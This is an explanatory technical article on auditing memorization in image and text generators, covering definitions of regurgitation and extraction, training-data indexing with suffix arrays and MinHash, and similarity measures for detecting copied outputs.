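# Searching training data for copies: how to audit memorization in image and text generators

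## What the audit compares, and what its terms mean

Generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from large collections of text or pictures, called training data. Most of what they produce is new, but some of it copies an item in the training data. A retrieval audit measures how much of the output is copied. The auditor collects a model's outputs, searches the training data for the closest match to each, and counts the matches close enough to call copies.

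Such tests began in privacy research. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases the model, which gives attackers access to it. Carlini helped lead the first studies, which lawyers now cite in copyright cases to argue both that models infringe and that they don't. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI.

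An audit looks for generated images that nearly match a training image. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, was trained on about 160 million captioned pictures, including a photograph of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) typed in her name and got the same photograph back, slightly grainier. They compared the two pictures pixel by pixel on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference). The difference was 0.031, and they counted the output as a copy. For comparison, re-saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a picture that was unmistakably him, but it differed from every training picture by more than 0.3, so they counted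 it as new.

### How a copy can come out without a stored file

Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is fewer than six per training picture, far too few to store the picture files. Language models don't store a library of documents either, and Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build them typically cannot say where in the parameters a given piece of information is. When a model outputs a copy, the copy results from how the model generates its output.

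A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A decoding rule then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The probability that sampling produces a whole passage of ℓ tokens after a prompt *p* is the product of the steps:

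$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_\ell \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell}P(y_t \mid p,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a passage. A 50-token passage whose every token has probability 0.5 will appear about once in a quadrillion attempts, whereas at 0.99 per token it will appear about three times in five. Training raises the probability of the tokens that followed one another in the training text. For most text, many continuations remain plausible, but for a memorized passage nearly all the probability is on a single token at each step. Lemley and Cooper describe an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated the entire 304-page book with a 99.2% match to the original.

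Diffusion models, the kind that includes Stable Diffusion, learn to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into a picture, and the network tries to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up a little at a time. If the network learned this task perfectly from a finite set of pictures, its best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image $x_t$ would be a weighted average of the training pictures $x_i$:

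$$\hat{x}=\sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

Here $a_t$ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes each training picture as pulling the noisy image toward itself, with a strength that depends on their distance. As the noise fades, the nearest picture gets all the weight and the output becomes a copy of it. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) says these last steps amount to nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training set.

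So a perfectly trained diffusion model could only copy its training images. Real models produce new pictures because they fall short of that optimum, and the gap widens as the training set grows relative to the model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the share of memorized outputs drops from near one to near zero as the dataset grows. A large model presumably still came close to the optimum on the Lotz portrait.

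### Memorization and its relatives

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) says that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Reconstruction* means recovery by any method, including methods nobody has yet invented. *Regurgitation* means that the model outputs a near-exact copy, whatever the user intended. If the user was trying to get the copy, the regurgitation is also *extraction*. A model therefore memorizes during training, whether or not anyone ever prompts it, while regurgitation and extraction happen only when someone runs the model.

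The definition excludes a good deal, including Cooper and Grimmelmann's example of generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. The character is easy to recognize, and the pictures may well raise copyright questions, but the model has not memorized the scene because no training picture shows it.

In *discoverable extraction*, the auditor already has the training item, gives the model its opening (the prefix), and checks whether the model produces the rest (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a suffix as extractable if greedy decoding from the prefix that preceded it in training reproduces it exactly. If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the auditor enters "My phone number is" and checks whether the model produces "555-6789". In *membership inference*, the auditor only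 tries to guess from the model's behaviour whether an item was in the training data.

The Lotz portrait can separate all of these:

- A parish newsletter editor types her name, wanting any picture of her, and the photograph appears. The model has regurgitated it.
- A researcher types her name in order to see whether the photograph will appear, and it does. That is extraction.
- An auditor takes the photograph's caption from the training set, uses it as the prompt and compares the result with the original. That is discoverable extraction.
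- An engineer recovers the photograph by analysing the parameters, without prompting. That is reconstruction by another route.
- A statistician adds noise to the photograph, finds that the model removes it unusually well, and concludes that the photograph was in the training set. That is membership inference, and no copy has come out.

Memorization makes the first four possible. Usage varies. For example, Nasr and colleagues use "reconstruction" only for recovering a whole image from a known part of it.

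Memorization can also be defined causally. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual memorization, the change in a model's predictions when a given item is left out of its training. This definition comes closest to the question people want answered, but measuring it requires training many more models. Few can pay for that when the models are large, so searching for copies serves as an affordable substitute.

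### Five steps and four claims

The audit has five steps.

1. State the claim. Name the model, the training data and the degree of likeness that will count as a copy, before looking at any results.
2. Index the data. Build a structure that finds a passage or picture without reading the whole collection for each query.
3. Generate outputs. Choose the prompts, the decoding rule and the number of attempts.
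4. Match. Find the nearest training item to each output and apply the standard set at the start. Near-duplicates, items that differ only by a crop or a changed word, need a rule of their own.
5. Compare with controls. Run the same procedure on items that the model cannot have memorized, and see how often those match too.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) demonstrate the middle steps at full scale in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They indexed the training text of three open language models, sampled ten continuations per prompt, and looked up every stretch of output in the index. A match confirms that the text occurs in the training data, which membership inference cannot do.

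Audits need the controls, though auditors have often treated them as optional. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a chat model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere word for word, and it repeated both sets equally well. An auditor who tried only the training passages could have reported massive memorization when the model was just copying its prompt. Carlini and colleagues used a second model as their control. They gave the same prompts to GPT-Neo, which had trained on the text, and to a similarly sized GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-Neo completed about 40% of the passages exactly. GPT-2 completed about 6%, and those were mostly number sequences and stock phrases that any competent model could guess.

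The claim being tested determines what the auditor should generate and compare. To estimate an overall memorization rate, the auditor needs a random sample of the training data. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with training text and estimated that it had memorized at least 1% of its training set. If the claim is about one named work, the auditor needs to go through that whole work, because an average over billions of documents gives almost no information about any one of them.

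The other two claims are negative, so the developer hopes the auditor will find nothing. A developer may say that it has *unlearned* certain data, meaning that it has changed a trained model to remove that data's influence or content. Or it may make a data-exclusion claim, that it never trained on the data.

### What raises memorization

Duplication has the best-documented effect on memorization. Each repetition of a passage leads training to raise the probability of the same tokens again. In the diffusion formula above, a picture that occurs a hundred times has a hundred times the weight. Observational studies have trouble isolating the effect, because a sentence that is repeated often may also be simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting passages into training data a randomly assigned number of times, from zero to 256, and training language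 models on the result. Memorization rose with the number of copies, but more slowly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, which suggests that it depends on how often an item occurs relative to the rest of the data.

Wei and colleagues also varied when they inserted passages during training. Memorization of passages inserted only in the first quarter had faded by the end, while passages inserted only in the last quarter were memorized better than those spread throughout.

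Larger models memorize more. In Carlini and colleagues' tests of the GPT-Neo family, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages the models reproduced exactly. Larger GPT-2 models showed no such growth on the same prompts, so better guessing does not explain the increase. Larger models presumably have more room to fit individual passages alongside general patterns, though Xiong and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

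Prompt length, by contrast, changes what the auditor finds without changing the model. A longer prefix rules out more of the alternative continuations. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from the largest GPT-Neo model with 50 tokens of prefix, and 65% with 450 tokens. (They had deliberately over-sampled repeated text, so neither figure is an overall rate.) About a third of the passages were therefore in the model but not extracted by the shorter prompt.

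### Finding a copy and finding none

A match is strong evidence of memorization when the copied material is long or distinctive and the prompt did not supply it. Many pictures would have suited the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", but the model returned one particular photograph. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the information needed to reproduce it can only have been in the model's parameters.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because a search can fail for many reasons unrelated to the model's contents. Lemley and Cooper ran the procedure that had produced *Harry Potter* on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. They got fluent prose in a similar style, but no copy. We can't tell from this experiment whether the model had not memorized the novel or whether other prompts would have brought it out.

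Other studies show how much memorization a reasonable search or choice of measure can miss. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would generate each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, and compared the results with those for a later book by the same author that the model could not have been trained on. By that test, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was nearly certain to be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. In one of Wei and colleagues' models, passages inserted four times already had detectably higher probabilities than passages never inserted, but a test that required exact reproduction detected no memorization until the passages had been inserted sixteen times.

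The prompts matter at least as much. When Barmina and colleagues prompted with ordinary sentences, the longest stretch that an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when they prompted with the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the models reproduced about as much training text as with those openings, or more, in three of four pairings of model and corpus, but most of it was licences, code and templates. An auditor could run any of these searches for a novel, find nothing, and still know little about whether the novel is in the model. A developer who cites a search that found nothing as proof of unlearning or exclusion therefore has to show that the same search finds copies in a model known to contain them.

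## Obtaining and indexing the training data

An audit can only find copies of items the auditor can search. Most developers keep their training data secret. An auditor may have all of it, part of it, a public collection that probably overlaps with it, or a few works that may have been in it. What a match or a miss means depends on which of these the auditor has.

### The full training set

A few developers publish both their models and the training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia language models in 2023 along with their training text, a collection called the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does the same for its OLMo models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) announced five more small models with open data and 1,707 snapshots saved during training, which let an auditor see when a model memorized a passage.

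When an auditor has the full training data, a match shows that the text was in the training set. If the search finds no match, the output copies nothing in that set, at least by the matching rule the auditor chose. An auditor can't call an output new without the full data.

The auditor has to search the data the model was actually trained on. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens and a 5.9-trillion-token mix built from it for the main stage of training. Ai2 publishes the pool and the mixes separately. Finding a passage only in the pool doesn't show that the model trained on it.

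Even with the complete training data, an auditor can be unsure which sequences a model has memorized. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled from a published list of sequences that Pythia models had memorized and could not reproduce 10–20% of the sample. The models usually got only a few tokens wrong, and the researchers suspect small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the original list. An auditor who relies on someone else's list should therefore test the sequences again.

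### Part of the training set

Sometimes the data is public but too large for the auditor to search in full. Early searches for copies in Stable Diffusion's output, for example, covered only 12 million of its training images. A match in a subset is as good as a match in the full dataset, but if the search finds no match, the source may still be in the unsearched data.

If the subset is a random sample, it's tempting to scale up the count. An auditor who indexes a tenth of the items has a one-in-ten chance of finding the source of any output whose source occurs once, so multiplying the matches by ten would give about the right total. But memorized items tend to occur many times. If an item occurs *k* times and the auditor indexes a random fraction *f* of the data, the chance that at least one copy is in the index is

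$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If an item has 30 copies in the training data, a random one-tenth sample has a 96% chance of containing at least one of them. For items this common, multiplying the number of matched items by ten would overstate the total almost tenfold. Unless the auditor knows how often the matched items occur in the full dataset, it is safer to report the raw count as a minimum.

### A public corpus in place of a secret one

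When a developer won't release the training data, auditors search a public collection of similar text. A match shows that the model reproduced text that exists elsewhere, but auditors can only infer that the model trained on it. That inference is strong for a long, distinctive passage and weak for a short one. Failing to find a match is little evidence against copying, because the source may be in training data that the public collection lacks.

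*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of suppressing passages that Meta's Llama 2 reproduces. Meta has not released Llama 2's training data, so the researchers took candidate passages from SlimPajama, a public collection. They kept 300 whose 20-token continuations the model reproduced closely. They wrote that these examples "establish reproduction but not training-set membership", which was enough because they only had to check whether the model stopped producing the text.

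The best-known search of a substitute corpus appears in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues combined four public text collections into a 9-terabyte corpus and searched it for text that ChatGPT had produced. They counted a passage as training data if at least 50 consecutive tokens of it occurred in the corpus, reasoning that a model is very unlikely to reproduce that much existing web text word for word unless it was trained on it. They found more than 10,000 distinct passages.

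Their count is a lower bound on what the model had memorized. The corpus held only part of the text OpenAI might have used, so the search could not detect copies of anything else. When the researchers looked up a sample of the outputs with a web search engine, they found about twice as many matches as they had found in the corpus. Exact matching over 50 tokens also misses copies with a changed word and short copies, such as a postal address. Generating more outputs would have produced more matches too. The bound assumes that the matches are not number sequences or stock phrases that GPT-2 could guess without training on the text. A larger corpus contains more of these.

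Newer web crawls, such as those from 2025, include pages that people wrote with chatbots, so a match might mean that the page's author copied the model's output. A crawl older than the model avoids this problem.

Researchers have occasionally used a phrase's absence from an index as evidence of its source. Ai2 describes a study of self-published novels on Amazon that looked for unusual phrases in passages flagged as AI-written. If a phrase never occurred in a large index of web text and occurred in very few books on Google Books, the researchers concluded with some confidence that it came from books. The Google Books search is essential because a count of zero in the web index only shows that the indexed text lacks the phrase.

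### A few known works

An author or publisher may have access only to their own works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues designed *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (2026) around this case. They measured how much of each of 200 books a range of models had memorized, which varied greatly between books and between models.

If a model reproduces a paragraph of a novelist's book, the developer may still not have had the book, because the paragraph may have come from a review or a website of quotations. The novelist can check by counting how often the paragraph occurs in a public index of web text. If it never occurs there, and the model can reproduce many other paragraphs from the book that don't occur there either, the book itself is the likely source. If the model fails to reproduce her text, that result applies only to the passages and prompts she tried.

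### Exact search with a suffix array

To make a large text searchable, auditors sort it in advance. A *suffix array* is a list of every position in a text, in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For "to be or not to be", it looks like this:

| Rank | Starting word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
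| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The computer stores the text and the middle column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. To find "to be", it checks the middle of the list, determines whether the phrase comes earlier or later alphabetically, discards the other half and repeats. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent, here at ranks 5 and 6, so the program can count them by finding just the first and last. Each check halves the list, so searching a text of 4.6 trillion tokens takes only about 42 checks.

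The same list gives the longest partial match. Suppose a model writes "to be and not", which isn't in the text. Alphabetically, the phrase belongs between ranks 5 and 6. Both neighbours begin with "to be" and neither continues with "and", so the longest match starting from the phrase's first word is two words. No other entry can match more, because alphabetical order puts the entry that shares the most opening words with the phrase next to it.

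In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 5 trillion tokens. Their index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. They indexed one 1.4-trillion-token collection in about two days on a single machine with 128 processors. The index stays on disk, and counting the occurrences of a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The public version had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025). In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page listed 13 indexes. The largest covered the 4.61 trillion tokens of training data for an OLMo 2 model, and none covered Olmo 3.

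Shrinking the index makes it practical to search a larger collection. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an FM-index, which compresses the text and stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, working out the others when a query needs them. The index takes up 44% as much space as the original text, but searches are slower. A count takes up to 0.4 seconds for a very short string and 8 to 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters, depending on the collection. By July 2026, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* offered about 83 terabytes of text, including the non-profit Common Crawl's seven monthly web crawls from January to July 2025. That is about nine times as much text as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had in 2023.

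### OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on top of infini-gram that traces a chatbot's response to its training data while the user waits. It works in five steps:

1. From each token of the response, find the longest stretch that occurs word for word in the training data, and drop any stretch that lies inside another. No stretch may run past a full stop or a line break.
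2. Estimate how rare each stretch is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Keep the rarest, one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents for each remaining stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation.

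In a test on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per response to search 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 has since connected the tool to Olmo 3.

OLMoTrace is useful for exploring a response, but its display is a poor basis for counting copies. For a 458-token response, only 23 stretches remain after the second step. A copied paragraph of five sentences appears as several matches because no stretch can cross a full stop, so a rule requiring 50 consecutive tokens would usually miss it. To count copies, an auditor should run the first step directly on the index, without the sentence rule or the filter. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also warn against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of the output. A phrase may occur in ten documents even though the model learned it from a thousand others.

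### Near-duplicates and MinHash

Changing one word splits an exact match into two shorter ones. Code shows the problem clearly, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing tool on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. The renaming had split the code into short fragments that many unrelated files share.

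An exact search can also miss text whose content is still in the data as near-duplicates. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it completed word for word. After they deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, it still completed about 40% of them. Some passages remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, while others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted approximate copies, the share fell to about 1%. An auditor who wants to know where an output came from therefore needs a search that allows for small edits.

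*MinHash* is the usual method for text. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words. The similarity *s* of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the total number of distinct runs in both. A 50-word passage has 48 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the original and the edited version share 45 of 51 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.88.

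Comparing the runs of every pair of texts would take far too long, so MinHash replaces each text's runs with a short signature. A hash function assigns each run a number that is effectively random but always the same for that run, and the program records the smallest number for each text. Every distinct run in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The recorded numbers match if that run appears in both texts, so they match with probability *s*, the fraction of distinct runs that the texts share. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.

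The program then divides the signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers each and looks for texts that agree on every number in at least one band. Two texts agree on a whole band with probability $s^r$ and fail to agree on any of the bands with probability $(1-s^r)^b$, so the chance of catching the pair is

$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

If a signature of 100 numbers is split into 20 bands of 5, a pair with similarity 0.8 has a 99.96% chance of being flagged as a candidate, a pair at 0.5 about 47%, and a pair at 0.3 about 5%. With 10 bands of 10, the chance falls to 68% at 0.8 and 1% at 0.5. More, shorter bands suit an audit better because the auditor compares the flagged pairs in full, so an unnecessary candidate only adds computing time, whereas the audit never recovers a missed pair.

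MinHash also works poorly when the texts differ greatly in length. If a 50-word output copies part of a 5,000-word article exactly, the two share 48 three-word runs out of about 5,000, so their similarity is about 0.01 and MinHash would almost certainly miss the copy. The auditor has to cut the training documents into overlapping passages about as long as the outputs, which makes the index much larger.

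### Searching images

Images need a different index, because cropping an image slightly or recompressing it as a JPEG changes nearly every pixel. The auditor computes a descriptor for each training image, a list of numbers that stays similar when someone crops or re-encodes the image. The auditor then looks for the descriptors closest to that of the generated image. At 512 four-byte numbers per image, descriptors for Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images take up about 330 gigabytes. A program can compare one output with all of them, but doing so for a million outputs would be slow.

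*Approximate nearest-neighbour search* saves time by skipping most of the comparisons. One common design sorts the descriptors into groups of similar ones and records the centre of each group. Suppose there are 10,000 groups of about 16,000 images each. For each output, the program finds the 20 closest centres and searches only those groups, so it makes about 330,000 comparisons instead of 160 million. It can also store compressed descriptors so that the whole index fits in memory, then recompute the distances for the best few matches from the original descriptors. Other designs link each image to its nearest neighbours and follow the links to images increasingly similar to the output.

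Each of these designs can miss the true nearest image. In the grouped design, that image may be in a neighbouring group that the program didn't search. Compression can also lower its rank. The auditor can measure both errors by running the full comparison on a few hundred outputs and checking how often the fast search finds the same image. It's also worth searching with cropped and re-encoded training images to test whether the descriptor recognises altered copies. If the search finds 90% of these known copies, the audit's count is probably too low by at least a tenth.

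### Choices that change the count

Two auditors with the same outputs and training data can count different numbers of copies if they normalize the text differently. Normalization means standardizing details such as capital letters, spacing and quotation marks before matching. Without it, a curly quotation mark in the training data doesn't match a straight one in the output, and infini-gram mini distinguishes capitals from small letters. Normalizing both the outputs and the training data finds more copies, but removing too much, such as all numbers and punctuation, makes different forms and tables look alike.

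Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. In infini-gram's indexes, the same 13 million documents contain 9.2 billion tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 8.0 billion with OLMo's. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 tokens as the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence. In these documents, 50 Llama 2 tokens correspond to about 44 OLMo tokens. Stating the minimum in characters or words as well makes counts easier to compare. The infini-gram index also finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter. Xu and colleagues avoided this by indexing raw bytes.

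Many developers remove duplicates before training, so the auditor should search the version the model was trained on. EleutherAI, for example, trained one set of Pythia models on the Pile and another on a deduplicated copy. An auditor who searches the deduplicated copy for a model trained on the original will undercount how often a passage occurred and can miss outputs that match a deleted variant. The opposite mistake can turn up text that wasn't in the model's training data.

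Finally, developers train models in several stages, and the later ones use different data. The OLMo 2 index contains 4,575 billion tokens from the main stage, 34 billion from a middle stage and 1.6 billion from the final stage, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Wei and colleagues found that models better memorize data inserted late in training, which suggests that the small later datasets matter more than their size implies. In one example from Liu, Blanton and colleagues, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool traced a line of its calculation to the final-stage data, which is less than 0.04% of the total. An auditor who had indexed only the main stage might have called that line new.

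## Deciding when an output counts as a copy

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a training item, even when the output is entirely new, so the auditor has to decide whether the two are similar enough for the output to count as a copy. This requires a measure that scores the similarity of each pair and a threshold beyond which a pair counts as a copy. The right measure and threshold depend on the kind of similarity the auditor is looking for.

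### Copying, resemblance and style

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted a generated image as a copy if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that also appears in a training image, identical except for minor changes such as a crop or a flip.

Resemblance is looser than copying, since two pictures resemble each other if they show the same person or the same kind of thing. The new picture of Barack Obama resembled many training photographs without copying any. Pictures can also share a style, such as an artist's colours and brushwork, without showing any of the same objects. Somepalli and colleagues left style out of their definition because people judge it very differently and because imitating a style usually doesn't infringe copyright.

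Some outputs fall between these categories. Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa*, then shortened the prompt until only "painting" and "wave" were left. Every picture still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. The similarity goes beyond style, but a redrawn wave may not closely match any part of the original.

Researchers also use the labels differently. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues described the Somepalli study as mainly about "style copying", although that study's definition excludes style. Auditors should therefore state their definition and publish some borderline pairs.

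### Comparing images pixel by pixel

The simplest measure for images compares the values at each position. If images *a* and *b* each consist of *d* values between 0 and 1, the distance that Nasr and colleagues used is

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

They counted an output of Stable Diffusion as a copy if this distance was at most 0.15.

Under this measure, different images with the same plain background can count as copies, because the matching background pixels dilute the differences elsewhere. Suppose two shop photographs share a grey background and each shows a different product filling a sixteenth of the frame. Even if the products differ by 0.4 at every pixel, the distance between the photographs is only √(0.4²/16) = 0.1, so they would count as copies. Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared generated images with one another. They cut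 each 512×512 image into 16 tiles of 128×128, measured the distance between corresponding tiles and kept the largest. If both products lie within the same tile, the distance between the photographs becomes 0.4.

Tiles don't help when the whole picture is plain. Nasr and colleagues also tested models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore divided each distance by half the average distance from the output $\hat{x}$ to its 50 nearest training images, the set *S*:

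$$\ell(\hat{x},x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{0.5\times\frac{1}{50}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)}$$

One generated image of sky was at a distance of 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images of sky were about as close. A true copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. Dividing each output's nearest distance by its average distance to the 50 nearest training images ranks the copy ahead of the sky. However, if the training set contains 50 near-duplicates of the original, all 50 are about equally close to the copy, and it gets about the same score as the sky, so the auditor should merge near-duplicates before computing the average.

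Pixel distance also misses copies that have shifted, because moving a picture by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values. Stable Diffusion's training used random square crops of non-square pictures, so a thorough comparison has to try every alignment of the output with the original.

### CLIP and SSCD

Descriptors avoid the alignment problem. The auditor usually compares two of them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The meaning of the score depends on how the network that computes the descriptors was trained.

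CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, so its descriptors mostly reflect what a picture shows. Two photographs of the same bridge taken on different days will get a high similarity score. Nasr and colleagues used CLIP to narrow their search to likely duplicates among the training images, because its 512 numbers take over 1,500 times less space than the pixels. But on CIFAR-10, they found that CLIP distance could not reliably identify the memorized images.

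*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SSCD, counts two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. During training, a program makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it, or by adding text or emoji. The network learns to give the two versions similar descriptors and all other pictures different ones. Training also pushes each descriptor away from its nearest unrelated neighbour. This spreads the descriptors out, so that a given similarity score means roughly the same thing for different kinds of picture.

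Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD can still match different photographs of one landmark and has trouble detecting a small copied part in a collage. It is also imprecise on images of text, partly because its training teaches it to ignore added words. *MONET* (2026), which describes a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators, gives two examples. Two bar charts with the same layout but unrelated data scored 0.92, and two images with the same portrait but different quotations scored 0.91. The charts are a false match. *MONET* counts the portraits as an error, but they are a copy under Somepalli and colleagues' definition. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that simple textures in images from Stable Diffusion can also produce falsely high SSCD scores.

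### Outputs that borrow from several images

CLIP and SSCD normally give a whole picture one descriptor, which causes trouble when an output combines two sources. Suppose a generated image contains a car from one training image and a tree from another. The auditor wants it to match both. But ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality:

$$d(\text{car image},\text{tree image})\le d(\text{output},\text{car image})+d(\text{output},\text{tree image})$$

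If an output draws on two unrelated training images that are 0.9 apart, it must be at least 0.45 from one of them, so an auditor using a threshold of 0.3 will miss at least one source.

Somepalli and colleagues got around this with a *split-product*, which divides each descriptor into chunks, compares corresponding chunks and keeps the highest score. A generated image can then match the car image in one chunk and the tree image in another, even if those two training images don't match each other in any chunk. They used this with DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images that computes a separate list of numbers for each small square of an image.

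The split-product also finds looser matches. For one Stable Diffusion picture, SSCD's ten best matches were all copies of the same training image, with outlines that lined up exactly. DINO's matches were more varied and resembled the generated picture more in subject than in detail.

### Which detector works best

Somepalli and colleagues tested ten detectors on ten collections of images. Five contained real photographs, and a correct match was another picture of the same thing, such as a building or bird species. For the other five, they made images that contained parts of other images. The table gives some of the results as mean average precision, which reaches 100 when a detector ranks every correct match above every wrong one. Swin is a network trained to classify photographs.

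| Detector | Same Paris building | Same toy or product | Pasted object or background | Pasted square | One square kept, rest redrawn | Average rank, all ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 72.1 | 68.5 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| CLIP | 68.9 | 73.2 | 20.4 | 59.5 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| SSCD | 45.8 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 89.8 | 96.1 | 4.2 |
| DINO, split-product | 45.4 | 50.1 | 46.4 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 4.1 |

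The average ranks are nearly level for Swin, SSCD and DINO because half the tests measure how well a detector finds resemblance and half measure how well it finds copies. Swin is the best of the ten detectors at recognizing a building, but it does badly on images in which the researchers kept one square and redrew the rest. For an audit of copying, a high score on the buildings is a warning, since a detector that matches two different photographs of Notre-Dame will produce false matches. A copy detector should also score low on the birds, where a correct match is just another bird of the same species, and SSCD had the lowest score of all ten.

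SSCD and DINO found pasted squares easily but did much worse when the researchers cut out an irregular object or background and altered it before pasting. Generated images that reuse a sofa or a face are probably closer to this harder test, so an auditor may miss many of them.

A similarity score doesn't show how much of a picture was copied. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) tested pairs of images that shared none, a quarter, half or all of their patches. SSCD scores varied widely among pairs with the same partial overlap, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the picture is a copy. The same was true of a detector trained to predict perceived resemblance on a scale from 0 to 5. Among generated images with the top score of 5, the reused share ranged from 4% to 93% by the paper's own measure.

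### Comparing text

The usual test for a language model is whether it reproduces a 50-token suffix exactly. Shorter suffixes are easier to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced 7.5% of 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also 1.8% of those from articles too new to be in that data. About a quarter of the apparent copies were therefore probably guesses.

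Three other measures allow for small edits:

- *Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the *normalized edit distance*, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones.
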